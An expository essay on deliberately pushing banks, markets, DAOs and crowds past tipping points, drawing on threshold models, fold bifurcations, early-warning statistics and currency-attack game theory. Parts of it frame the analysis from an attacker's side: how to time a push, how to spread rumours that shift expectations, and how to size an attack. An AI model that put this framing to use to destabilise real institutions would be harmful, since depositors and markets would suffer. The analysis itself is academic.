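# Deliberately Pushing Complex Systems Past Tipping Points: Bank Runs, Market Attacks, Governance Takeovers and Information Cascades

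## What a tipping point is and what counts as steering towards one

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. Disturbances fade if the system stays short of the threshold, but once it crosses, the change continues even if the original disturbance stops. The economist Thomas Schelling, following earlier work by Morton Grodzins, developed a theory of tipping to explain racial segregation in American neighborhoods (Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues, 2020, *Social tipping processes for sustainability*). Researchers have also applied the idea to riots, revolutions, smoking, financial crises, coral reefs and ice sheets.

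Much of that work treats tipping as something that happens to a system. Deliberate tipping is the narrower case in which an actor tries to push the system over the threshold and relies on the system's own feedback to cause most of the change. Someone who frightens depositors into emptying a bank's vault has tipped the bank, but a robber who empties it has not.

Four settings are open to this kind of steering. A bank lends money for years but owes its depositors cash on demand, so it can fail within days if depositors copy each other's withdrawals, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. In a financial market, a falling price can force some holders to sell, which lowers the price further. A DAO (decentralized autonomous organization) puts its funds and rules under the control of token holders, who vote through software, so anyone who gathers enough tokens for a single vote may be able to take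 over the treasury. In a crowd, whether in a square or on a website, people look at what others have done before they choose.

### Resting states and the way back

Bank runs, market attacks, governance takeovers and information cascades all happen in complex systems. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2020) defines these as systems of many interacting components. In city traffic, for example, when one driver brakes, the next has to brake too, so a jam can form without any driver planning it.

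The interactions that matter most for tipping are feedback loops. A reinforcing loop amplifies a change, as when a microphone too close to its loudspeaker turns a faint hum into a howl. A balancing loop counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when a room cools. Real systems contain both, but Eker, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *A dynamic systems approach to harness the potential of social tipping*, complain that writers on social tipping tend to look only at reinforcing loops. Most of the 36 papers they sorted followed these and left out balancing loops. That would be a bad omission in a study of attacks, because a balancing loop, such as bargain hunters buying when a price falls, may make an attack fail.

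A plastic ruler illustrates most of the remaining vocabulary. If you stand one between your palms and press lightly, it stays straight and springs back when nudged sideways, so straight is its stable resting state. If you press harder, at some point straightness stops being stable and the ruler bows to the left or right. Either bow will hold, so the ruler now has two stable resting states instead of one. A bifurcation is a change of this sort in the number or stability of resting states as a condition, here the pressure of the palms, slowly varies.

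If you push the bowed ruler sideways a little, it returns to the same bow. All the positions from which it returns make up that bow's basin of attraction, and the bow's resilience is the size of the smallest push that gets the ruler out of the basin. If you push the ruler past the middle, it snaps across by itself and stays there when you take your finger away. Bringing it back takes another push from the other side. This is called hysteresis, which means that removing the original push is not enough to reverse the change.

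Kelp forests show the same thing on a larger scale. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when the predators of sea urchins decline, the urchins overgraze the kelp until only a barren remains. The successful restorations it reports changed the condition and the state at the same time, by supporting the predators and removing urchins.

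A large change is not necessarily a tipping point. A share price that drops ten percent on bad news and stays there may simply reflect the news, with no feedback involved. Eker and colleagues, who think people overuse the term, list four attributes of a tipping point: alternative stable states, nonlinearity, reinforcing feedback and limited reversibility.

### One hundred people in a square

Unlike a ruler, people watch each other. Often, the more people take an action, the more each person gains from taking it, which economists call strategic complementarity. For example, the first person to walk out of a dull lecture is much more conspicuous than the thirtieth.

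In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) turned this into a model. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must have joined before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's running example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people join.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still gets broken, but nobody else joins. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the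 first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a deranged troublemaker among them, even though the crowds differ only by one step in one person's threshold.

Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined the riot by step t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the condition for everyone in a group of N to join, which is that at every level L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The first crowd meets this condition at every level, but the second fails at L = 1 because only one person in it has a threshold of 1 or less.

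Granovetter also considered a more natural case than the perfect ladder, in which thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to roughly six. Just beyond that, it jumps to nearly 100. This is a true bifurcation because the low resting state disappears at the critical spread, even though the average threshold hasn't changed. Chance in who turns up also matters. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose population has the ladder of thresholds, about half of them end with one rioter or none.

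Macy and Evtushenko relaxed the assumption that people switch at an exact number. In their version, the chance of joining rises smoothly as the count approaches and passes a person's threshold, and people can also drop out again. A little of this randomness removed most of the sensitivity to one person's absence, because someone will sooner or later join even when the count is slightly below their threshold. In groups with too few instigators, the same randomness sometimes started a cascade that the exact model rules out. The more reliable part of Granovetter's result is therefore that the spread of thresholds can matter more than their average. Whether a real crowd acts probably depends on one person less often than the example suggests.

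Granovetter concedes that thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and Winkelmann and colleagues do not expect every social system to have one well-defined threshold on one indicator. An attacker who thinks they know where the tipping point is will often be guessing.

### Weakness, herding and intent

A system can collapse because it was already failing, because many people reacted the same way without meaning to cause a collapse, or because somebody deliberately brought it down. Later accounts often don't distinguish between these causes.

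Bank history offers strong evidence that weak finances cause bank failures. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) used data on most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024 to show that simple measures from published accounts predict failure well. Before they fail, banks show mounting losses, shrinking solvency and a growing reliance on expensive funding. The Richmond Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, reports that the national bank regulator attributed less than 2 percent of failures between 1863 and 1937 to runs, although runs were common in those years. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), the same three economists add that strong banks typically survived runs by signaling their strength, cooperating with other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. They see this as reason to qualify the view that a small shock can make a bank fail through self-fulfilling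 panic.

That is good evidence against the idea that rumors bring down healthy banks. It is weaker evidence that runs do not matter, because a weak bank has little resilience, and a run may still determine when it fails and how much damage follows. The economists also find that runs on weak banks came with much larger declines in local lending and manufacturing than runs on strong ones.

Herding covers two different things. In the first, people act alike without responding to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at the same time because it has started to rain. Depositors who read the same bad accounts on the same morning could empty a bank in the same way. In the second, people do respond to each other, but produce an outcome that few of them want. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys,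 most of whom had no particular wish to break the law. Each joined in because he would have lost status by holding back, so even a unanimous outcome can be poor evidence of what anyone intended.

The order of events is also weak evidence that one system tipped the next. Hastings and colleagues point out that systems under a common pressure can tip one after another, each at its own threshold, and look like a chain reaction even though none affected the others. They mention the Arab Spring of 2010–2011, when protests spread from country to country but rising food prices were also putting pressure on the whole region.

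Showing intent requires evidence about the actor. The most direct evidence is messages from before the event that set out a plan. A financial position that pays off only if the fall happens also suggests intent, especially if the actor built it shortly before speaking in public. So does conduct that loses money unless others follow, such as selling quickly at poor prices when selling slowly would have raised more.

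Most of this behaviour could be innocent, so intent is usually in dispute. An investor who bets against a company and then publishes the reasons may sincerely believe them. A depositor who withdraws and tells friends to do the same may be trying to protect them, and the clumsy seller may just need cash. The push itself may also be too small to distinguish from noise. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point (2014)* models systems that are already passing through a bifurcation and could settle in any of several states. In the model, one well-timed push about as large as the background noise was enough to select the final state with high probability.

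A system can be both weak and deliberately attacked, since an attacker has every reason to pick a weak target. People accused of causing a collapse can answer that the system was rotten, and they will often be right, but this does not rule out that they intended the collapse. We can also know that somebody meant to cause a collapse without knowing whether it would have happened anyway. The student movement FridaysForFuture, for example, openly wanted to tip European climate policy. Winkelmann and colleagues report that the share of Germans who named the environment as an important problem rose from roughly 5 percent in the fall of 2018 to between 40 and 60 percent a year later. The rise coincided with the large protests, but we cannot determine from polls alone how much of it the protests caused.

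### Three levers

An actor who wants the change can push the system's state, weaken its resilience beforehand, or change what people expect others to do. All three are possible in Granovetter's second crowd, which stalled at one rioter.

In the riot example, pushing the system's state means adding a rioter. If an outsider breaks a second window, the two people with thresholds of 2 join in, then the person with threshold 3, and the rest follow. In *Sensitive intervention points in the post-carbon transition*, Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues want to use tipping points to speed up the move away from fossil fuels. They call this kind of push a kick, which changes the system's position but not its rules. According to Hastings and colleagues, a series of shocks that are each too small to tip a system can still tip it if they arrive before the system has recovered.

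Weakening resilience means lowering the thresholds. If the police leave the square, the risk of arrest drops, and one of the people who would have waited for two others now waits for only one. The lone window-breaker is then enough to tip the crowd. Similarly, easing the palms apart a little lets a lighter push flip the ruler. Weakening resilience overlaps with what Farmer and colleagues call a shift, a change in the rules themselves. Their example is the UK's Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a long-term target and created an independent review body, making it harder for later governments to backslide. They admit that kicks and shifts are difficult to tell apart in practice and that most interventions mix the two.

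A crowd can also be tipped by changing its members' expectations, which a ruler does not have. If a rumor spreads through the square that two people have joined the riot when only one has, the two people with thresholds of 2 join, making three rioters. True information can have the same effect. Farmer and colleagues cite work on revolutions in which a few radicals set off an uprising simply by showing the majority how many others already shared their beliefs. A depositor who truthfully tells the others that half the bank's customers have left also changes their expectations, on purpose or not.

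## How small a push can be, and whether it gives a warning

The size of the push that an attacker needs depends on how close the system already is to its tipping point. A single equation is enough to show this:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the confidence of a bank's depositors, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The condition r, such as the quality of the bank's loans, changes much more slowly. The system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero.

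When r = 0, x changes at the rate x − x³, which is zero at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. If a push raises x from 1 to 1.1, the rate becomes −0.23 and x falls back. If a push lowers x to 0.9, the rate becomes 0.17 and x rises back. The upper state is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is the lower one at −1. The middle state is unstable, because a system at 0.1 drifts up to 1 and a system at −0.1 drifts down to −1. It is the boundary between the two basins of attraction, so an attacker has to push the system down by just over 1 to get it out of the upper state.

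As r falls, the upper state moves down and the boundary moves up until they meet and both disappear. They meet where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero, which gives x ≈ 0.577 and r ≈ −0.385. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. Below that value of r, only the lower state remains, and the system falls to it without any push. The system returns to the upper state only if r rises above +0.385, an effect called hysteresis.

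| Condition r | Upper state | Boundary | Smallest push out of the upper state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| below −0.385 | none | none | none needed |

The system loses most of its resilience late. At r = −0.30, it is more than three quarters of the way to the fold but still has 45 percent of its original resilience. Close to the fold, the push needed to tip the system shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so the last small worsening of conditions removes a lot of resilience. For real banks and markets, we have no ready equation for calculating the tipping boundary, and where people watch each other, the boundary also depends on what they believe the others will do.

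### Noise and speed

A slow drift past the fold is called bifurcation-induced tipping. Hastings and colleagues list several other kinds of tipping, two of which can tip a system that never reaches the fold.

In noise-induced tipping, r stays fixed and random disturbances carry the system over the boundary. The upper state is like a valley, and the boundary is like the ridge beside it. The logarithm of the average wait to escape is proportional to the height of the ridge divided by the square of the noise strength. In the fold model, the ridge is 0.25 high at r = 0 and only about 0.00035 high at r = −0.38. With a noise strength of 0.1, this change in r shortens the average wait from longer than anyone could observe to almost nothing.

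In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. Suppose that r = 0 but both resting states and the boundary rise at a constant speed v. The system follows the upper state but lags behind it. Its position relative to the moving boundary, y = x − vt, satisfies dy/dt = −v + y − y³, which is the fold equation with −v in place of r. If v is above 0.385, the system therefore drops out of the upper basin, even though the upper state always exists and stays 1 unit above the boundary. Similarly, a bank might cope with a rise in interest rates over ten years, as old loans mature and it makes new ones at the higher rate, but fail if the same rise takes one year.

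A deliberate push is usually closest to what Hastings and colleagues call shock tipping, in which one large disturbance moves the system out of its basin of attraction. They add that if a system moves in cycles, the same disturbance may tip it at one point in the cycle but not at another. For example, a drought that an animal population survives when its numbers are high may wipe it out when they are low.

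### What counts as an attack

*Models and Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Complex Adaptive Systems* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) formalizes this picture. It models the system as dx/dt = f(x, β), where x is the system's state and β is its environment, and defines an attack as an intentional manipulation that sends the system into states its owners do not want. An attack on the state is a kick that adds something to x, while an attack on the dynamics adds something to β and is closer to a shift.

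In the fold model at r = 0, an attack on the state has to move x by just over 1, while an attack on the dynamics has to move r by just over 0.385. We cannot tell from these numbers which attack is easier, because moving x by one unit may take a very different amount of effort from moving r by one unit. An attack on the dynamics also has to keep r past the fold for long enough. Hastings and colleagues note that a system can escape tipping if the condition crosses the threshold only briefly. Combining the two attacks can take less effort than using either alone. If an attacker first lowers r to −0.30, the push needed on x falls by more than half.

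Behzadan and Munir define resilience against an attack as the attacker's minimum cost of success. They define vulnerability as the reciprocal of the minimum cost of doing the greatest achievable damage. They set the lowest possible cost at 1, so vulnerability lies between 0 and 1. If the cost is the size of the push, their resilience is the same as the distance to the boundary in the table.

Measuring resilience by the cost of a push is useful to defenders because it includes defenses that raise the cost without moving the boundary, such as prosecuting people who spread false rumors about banks. But it leaves out what the attacker stands to gain. A system that costs a lot to tip may still attract attackers if they could gain even more by tipping it.

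Behzadan and Munir also simulated attacks, including one on a power grid, in which a program learned by trial and error how to do the most damage with the least effort. The program first had to estimate how its target behaved, and Behzadan and Munir warn that its success depended heavily on how good that estimate was.

### Choosing the moment and the direction

Pushes of the same size can have very different effects depending on when they come. *Controlling systems that drift through a tipping point* shows how a well-timed push can select the state that a system settles in after a bifurcation. Nishikawa and Ott's model has two such states, and their basins form interleaved stripes that are extremely thin near the bifurcation. A push before the bifurcation is useless because the slightest noise moves the system from one stripe into the next. Some time afterwards, the stripes around the system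 are wide enough for a small push to place it safely inside one that leads to the state the attacker wants. If the attacker waits too long, the system is deep inside a wide stripe and only a large push will get it out.

A push at the best moment had to be 3.3 to 9.8 times as large as the noise to produce the desired outcome 90 percent of the time. That is small, but it required an accurate model of the system, which Nishikawa and Ott admit does not exist for the climate, one of their main examples. The push also only selects an outcome once the collapse has begun, so it would be more useful for deciding what becomes of a failing company than for making a healthy one fail.

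The direction of a push matters when a system has many parts. *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network* (Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay, 2022) models countries whose ties can be friendly or hostile. One force pulls each tie back to its usual level, and another makes countries side with their friends' friends and their enemies' enemies. When the second force is weak, the network settles into peace. When it is strong, the peaceful state disappears through a fold bifurcation. In between, peace and general war are both stable, so a crisis can tip the network from one to the other.

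The three researchers then looked for the smallest total change in ties that would start a war. This change follows the pattern that the existing ties already reinforce most strongly, which is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of usual ties. The network tips when its eigenvalue reaches a critical value. The researchers filled the matrix with data on the alliances, rivalries and disputes of five European powers in 1913. The eigenvalue was 6.01 and the critical value 8.33, so the smallest effective push had size 2.32. This push set Germany and Austria-Hungary against France and Russia, with Britain only loosely attached to the Franco-Russian side. Pushing most of the powers into one friendly bloc instead took a change four times as large.

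The researchers chose the strengths of the two forces, so 2.32 does not measure how close Europe was to war. The alliances were also in the data, so it is unsurprising that the model produced the right sides. The more useful result is that a network already split into two camps tips more easily, and a push along the split is much more efficient than one across it.

Tipping one system can also tip others linked to it. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) connected many copies of the fold equation so that when one tipped, it moved its neighbors' r closer to their tipping points. In random networks with links of moderate strength, the first copy to tip was followed by either almost none of the others or almost all of them. Networks were more vulnerable when a copy's neighbors were also linked to each other. An attacker may therefore need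 only enough force to tip the weakest member of a closely linked group.

### How slow recovery could give a warning

As a system nears its fold, a smaller push is enough to tip it. The system also recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Defenders may therefore be able to tell that the fold is near without knowing the system's equation.

Near a resting state, the force pulling the system back is nearly proportional to its displacement, y. This gives dy/dt = −ky, where k is the recovery rate, so after time t the displacement has shrunk to e^(−kt) of its original size. In the fold model, k at the upper state is 3x² − 1. It falls from 2 at r = 0 to 0.19 at r = −0.38, and reaches zero at the fold. Throughout, k is between 1.7 and 2 times the smallest push that would tip the system, so measuring k would give a good estimate of the system's resilience.

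Real systems constantly receive small shocks, so k can be estimated from ordinary data. After one time step, a fraction e^(−k) of a displacement remains. If new shocks are independent of old ones, the correlation between one observation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore e^(−k). *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) describes a rise in this autocorrelation as an increase in the system's short-term memory.

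The variance rises too. If shocks of strength σ add σ² of variance per unit of time, and recovery removes variance at a rate of 2k times its current level, the two balance when the variance is σ²/(2k). So if k falls from 1 to 0.1, autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and variance increases tenfold.

Autocorrelation is better evidence than variance, because bigger shocks with no change in k raise variance but not autocorrelation. However, Hastings and colleagues point out that if the shocks become more correlated over time, both measures can increase in a system that has no tipping point.

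Morrison and colleagues tried the method on the four decades before the First World War. They treated each military dispute between the great powers as a small disturbance and measured how fast relations recovered. In their model, recovery slowed as war approached, as the theory predicts, but the recovery rates in the historical data varied widely and did not fall consistently.

### The record in financial markets

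Markets are a good place to test these signals because they have long price records and well-known crashes. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, examined three American stock indices and two European ones. They removed the long-term trend from each index and checked whether the remaining fluctuations became more autocorrelated or more variable before major crashes. Autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none, but variance rose strongly before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008.

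Rising variance, however, was a poor warning sign. In 115 years of daily data on the Dow Jones index, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods with a very strong upward trend in variability. They matched nine of these to a crisis and counted the other seven as false alarms. The nine include a signal that ended in May 1927, more than two years before the crash of 1929, and one matched to a crisis in Israel in 1983. If those two are counted as false alarms instead, false alarms outnumber hits by nine to seven. The reported lead times range from three months to five years, so even a correct warning would have been hard to act on.

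They conclude that crashes probably happen because the shocks grow, and that markets can crash while still far from a fold. When they raised only the noise in a version of the fold equation, variance rose before the system tipped but autocorrelation did not, as in the markets. This supports their explanation, but other models could presumably produce the same pattern.

Unlike the previous study, Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, found evidence of slowing down in stock indices before Black Monday in 1987. Their results were mixed or insignificant for the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008. For 2008 they also tested a measure of credit risk and a volatility index. Both teams used the S&P 500 index for 1987, so their disagreement probably comes from settings such as the length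 of the data window. A regulator in 1987 could not have known which settings to trust.

Newer tests have not shown the signal to be more reliable. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024) examines 20 percent falls in individual stocks and reports a weak rise in volatility beforehand but no trend in autocorrelation. The method also failed in a study of honey bee colony collapse, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026).

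*Where does the criticality live?* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests, which covers seven crashes in bitcoin perpetual futures between 2022 and 2025. Perpetual futures are contracts with no expiry date that let people bet on the price with borrowed money. When a trader's losses pass a limit, the exchange closes the position by force, which moves the price further and pushes other traders past their limits. On October 10, 2025, after a surprise announcement of 100 percent tariffs on Chinese imports, this loop forced the closure of more than $19 billion of positions in about 1.6 million accounts.

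Garcia Seuma tried 39 combinations of settings for every crash, because the choice can decide the result. In five of the seven crashes, the autocorrelation of the price rose significantly in 67 to 85 percent of the combinations. In the other two, the February and October 2025 crashes set off by sudden tariff news, it did so in 3 and 10 percent.

Before the October crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow rather than in the price, but this pattern did not hold across the other crashes. The only change that came before every crash with data was a fall in the variance of the balance between aggressive buying and selling. Garcia Seuma compared this fall with 300 ordinary periods and found that chance was very unlikely to explain it across the six crashes together. But two of the six looked like ordinary periods when taken individually, so the measure could not serve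 as an alarm.

The price signal appeared before five of the seven crashes, but Garcia Seuma made the comparison with ordinary periods only for order flow, so we do not know how often the price signal appears when no crash follows. Garcia Seuma also based the division into slow and sudden crashes on these same seven events, and presents it as a hypothesis for others to test.

Some researchers are more optimistic about finding warning signs. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008 had recognizable precursors, including accelerating growth, assets that increasingly moved together, and volatility that was often stable or falling. Stable or falling volatility is compatible with the rising variance that Guttal and colleagues found, because volatility describes daily returns and they measured how far prices strayed from their trend. They also found that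 volatility did not rise consistently before every crash. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* looks for warnings in the changing links between markets. Precursors of four famous crashes are easy to find in hindsight, so a convincing test would also have to count the times when the same signs appeared and no crash followed.

### Why a sudden push can arrive without a signal

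Even a perfect detector of critical slowing down would miss many attacks, because it detects a gradual loss of resilience, and a strong enough push can tip a system without one. If the fold system sits at r = 0 and somebody suddenly pushes it down by 1.1, k stays at 2 and autocorrelation at 0.14 until the push, so the earlier data look normal. Large single shocks also typically gave no warning in two economic models that Guttal and colleagues tested. The two surprise tariff crashes fit this explanation, although neither was a deliberate test of it.

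Defenders may detect an attacker who first weakens the system, if the weakening is slow enough and they are watching the right variable. Hastings and colleagues describe linked systems in which pressure on the first one tips only the second. The first shows no sign of trouble, so monitoring it alone would give no warning.

Defenders may do better to ask how large a push the system could survive, which they can answer without predicting whether or when anyone will attack. *Network Resilience* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2020) counts more than 70 definitions of resilience in the scientific literature. Some concern the largest disturbance a system can take without changing state, and others concern how fast it recovers. Analysts who look for critical slowing down measure the recovery speed and infer the largest survivable disturbance from it. This works in the fold model, where both shrink together,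 but it can fail badly elsewhere. A bank with $10 billion in cash will pay out $1 billion just as promptly as a bank with $100 billion. They recover at the same speed, but the first bank is much closer to running out.

The direct way to assess a bank's vulnerability is to compare the cash it could raise in a day with the deposits customers could withdraw in a day. In a DAO, anyone can work out from public records how many more votes a proposal would need. Such calculations can be wrong, particularly about how people will behave, but they at least estimate the quantity that matters to an attacker. Defenders can also use them to see what to change. If the results are public, though, attackers can use them to pick a target.

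### What an attacker has to know

An attacker would need to know the system's current state, the location of the boundary, the most efficient direction to push and the strength of the noise to use the smallest possible push. Behzadan and Munir treat gathering this information as an attack in itself, which they call passive because it adds nothing to the system.

Estimates of how near a system is to tipping can be very poor. Suppose the true recovery rate k is 0.1 and the attacker has 100 observations. The standard error of the autocorrelation is then about 0.04, so an estimate of k within one standard error could lie between 0.05 and 0.15. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (Kang, 2026) gives a worse example from a real market. It estimates how many further surges of trading each surge by individual Korean investors sets off, where an average of 1 would mean that surges can sustain themselves.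 The estimate was 0.998, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.05 to 0.66, which does not contain the estimate. An attacker could conclude that the market was on the edge or that it was fairly safe, depending on which figure they believed.

Noise also limits how small a useful push can be. With a noise strength of 0.1, the formula σ²/2k implies that the fold system typically strays about 0.05 from its upper state at r = 0, where the push needed to tip it is 1. At r = −0.38, the formula gives 0.16, which is more than the 0.11 needed, so the system would soon tip without an attacker. An attacker can therefore use the tiny pushes in the bottom rows of the table only in a very quiet system, or for a very short time before the system tips on its own. In most other cases, the attacker has to push several times harder than the noise or wait for a collapse that was coming anyway.

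People also react to what an attacker does, which the fold equation leaves out. A bank under pressure can borrow, an exchange can stop trading, and buyers may appear once a price looks too low. Each of these moves the boundary after the attacker has measured it. Behzadan and Munir's program dealt with this by updating its estimate after every action, but that takes time and gives the defenders more to observe. An attacker who is unsure where the boundary is can push much harder than the minimum, but this costs more and raises the risk of being caught.

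## How one large player changes what everyone else does

In the fold equation, the condition r determines how hard an attacker has to push. When the system consists of people deciding whether to join an attack, the push needed also depends on what they expect each other to do. Economists have studied this mostly with a game about currency attacks.

A government that pegs its currency promises to exchange it for another at a fixed rate. A trader attacks the peg by borrowing the currency and selling it. If the peg collapses, the trader buys the currency back cheaply, repays the loan and keeps the difference. While the peg holds, the central bank has to buy the currency that traders sell, which uses up its foreign reserves. Each seller therefore makes the others more likely to succeed, an effect called strategic complementarity.

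*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) set out the standard model of currency attacks, in which the profit from a successful attack depends on how far the currency would fall. In a simpler version, that profit is fixed. The peg has strength θ and breaks if the share of traders attacking it reaches θ. Attacking costs t, mostly the extra interest on the borrowed currency. If the peg breaks, each attacker receives 1, for a net gain of 1 − t. If it holds, each attacker loses t. A trader who stays out gets nothing in either case.

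### Two outcomes or one

If θ is zero or less, the peg falls even if nobody attacks. If θ is above 1, it survives even if everybody does. When θ is in between, Morris and Shin call the currency "ripe for attack".

Suppose θ = 0.6 and t = 0.4, and this is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If all the traders expect each other to attack, each gains 0.6 by joining, and the peg falls. If they all expect each other to stay out, a lone attacker would lose 0.4, so nobody attacks and the peg survives. Either expectation would prove correct, and the model doesn't determine which one the traders will hold.

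Morris and Shin objected that this leaves the timing of attacks unexplained. By most accounts, the European pegs that broke in the early 1990s had been ripe for attack for at least two years before they broke, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year. Morris and Shin addressed this by giving each trader a slightly different view of θ. A coordination game in which each player sees the true conditions with a small private error is called a global game.

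Suppose each trader attacks if their own reading of θ is below some cutoff x*, and let θ* be the strength at which the peg only just falls. Two conditions determine both numbers:

1. When the true strength is θ*, the share of traders with readings below x* must be exactly θ*, because that is the share needed to break the peg.
2. A trader whose reading is exactly x* must be indifferent between attacking and staying out, so the chance that the peg falls, as this trader sees it, must equal the cost t.

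Let the errors have size σ and a distribution F that is symmetric around zero. The conditions are then:

F((x* − θ*)/σ) = θ*

F((θ* − x*)/σ) = t

The two expressions inside F differ only in sign. For a symmetric distribution F(−z) = 1 − F(z), so t = 1 − θ*, which gives

θ* = 1 − t

The result does not depend on how large or small the errors are, as long as they are not zero and the traders have no other information about θ.

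A more intuitive argument gives the same result. The borderline trader cannot tell whether most other readings are higher or lower, so every share of attackers from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. The chance that the share is at least θ* is 1 − θ*, and the trader is indifferent when this equals t. The 1998 paper has a different formula because Morris and Shin gave the borderline trader even odds of success. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) uses a later derivation by Heinemann, which matches the one here.

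With t = 0.4, the threshold is 0.60. If errors are spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the cutoff x* is 0.602. At θ = 0.59, every trader's reading is below the cutoff, so they all attack, while at θ = 0.62 nobody attacks.

The other outcome disappears because each trader's decision depends on what traders with more extreme readings will do. A trader who reads −0.02 knows that the peg will fall anyway, and attacks. Someone with a slightly higher reading knows that everyone below will attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for them too, and so on upwards. Similarly, traders with readings above 1 stay out, which leads those with slightly lower readings to stay out too, and so on downwards. The two chains meet at x*, so traders with readings below it attack and those above it stay out.

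The model requires traders to reason through many layers of what others know. With errors of up to 0.01, a trader who reads 0.6 can be sure that the peg would survive if nobody attacked, that everyone knows this, that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for about 30 layers, but no further. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people do not get beyond about three layers, so if real traders behave as the model predicts, they probably do so for a simpler reason.

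The central bank can lower the threshold by raising the cost of attacking, t. If higher interest rates raise t from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and pegs with strengths between those two values become safe.

### Adding a player with a tenth of the money

Now give one player a share λ of all the money that traders can use, and suppose everyone knows that this player will attack. The small traders hold the remaining 1 − λ. If a share s of them attack, the total attack is λ + (1 − λ)s, so the peg falls if

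s ≥ (θ − λ)/(1 − λ)

For the small traders, this is the old game with a weaker peg. The borderline small trader again thinks every value of s equally likely, so the chance of success is 1 − (θ − λ)/(1 − λ), which simplifies to (1 − θ)/(1 − λ). Setting this equal to t gives

θ* = 1 − t + λt

With t = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, adding the large player raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64. At θ = 0.63, nobody would attack without the large player. Its own 10 percent is far less than the 63 percent needed to break the peg, but its presence leads nearly everyone else to attack, and the peg falls.

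The traders' total is still 1 with the large player included, but the small traders can now be certain about a tenth of it. If the large player brought its 10 percent as extra money instead, the threshold would rise by the full 0.1, to 0.70.

The large player matters only in a narrow range. A peg with a strength of 0.59 would have fallen anyway, and one with a strength of 0.65 survives the attack, which costs the player t per unit sold. The width of the range is λt, so it shrinks as attacking gets cheaper, because small traders are then more willing to attack on their own. At t = 0.1, a 10 percent player moves the threshold only from 0.90 to 0.91.

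### Size, information and being seen

In this simplified case, the large player attacked no matter what. In the full model, from *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2004), the large player also sees θ with an error and decides whether to attack. The title refers to George Soros, the financier famous for the 1992 attack on the pound.

The outcome depends on who has the better information and on whether the small traders see the large player's move before making their own. Corsetti and colleagues give formulas for the extreme cases, in which all errors are tiny but one side's are far smaller than the other's. With t = 0.4 and λ = 0.1, the peg falls below these strengths:

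| What the small traders see | Large player much better informed | Large player much worse informed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as everyone moves at once | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| The large player attacks first | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| The large player holds back | 0.00 | 0.54 |

When everyone moves at once, a well-informed large player has the same effect as one who is certain to attack, because the small traders can predict that this player will attack whenever the peg is about to fall. A badly informed one has no effect at this size, because the small traders cannot predict the direction of its error. The threshold always rises when the large player is better informed, but not always when the player is larger. Corsetti and colleagues could not rule out that a slightly larger player would sometimes lower it. When errors are tiny, however, the threshold is never lower than it would be without a large player.

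The large player has a much greater effect when the small traders can see what it does. If it is far better informed and moves first, they ignore their own information and copy its move. Any peg that could fall does so if the player attacks, and any peg that could survive does so if they see it hold back. The player's size does not appear in the formulas for this case, so a reputation for knowing more can replace money. Even a badly informed player who moves first removes the small traders' uncertainty about its position, which shifts the threshold to 0.64 or 0.54.

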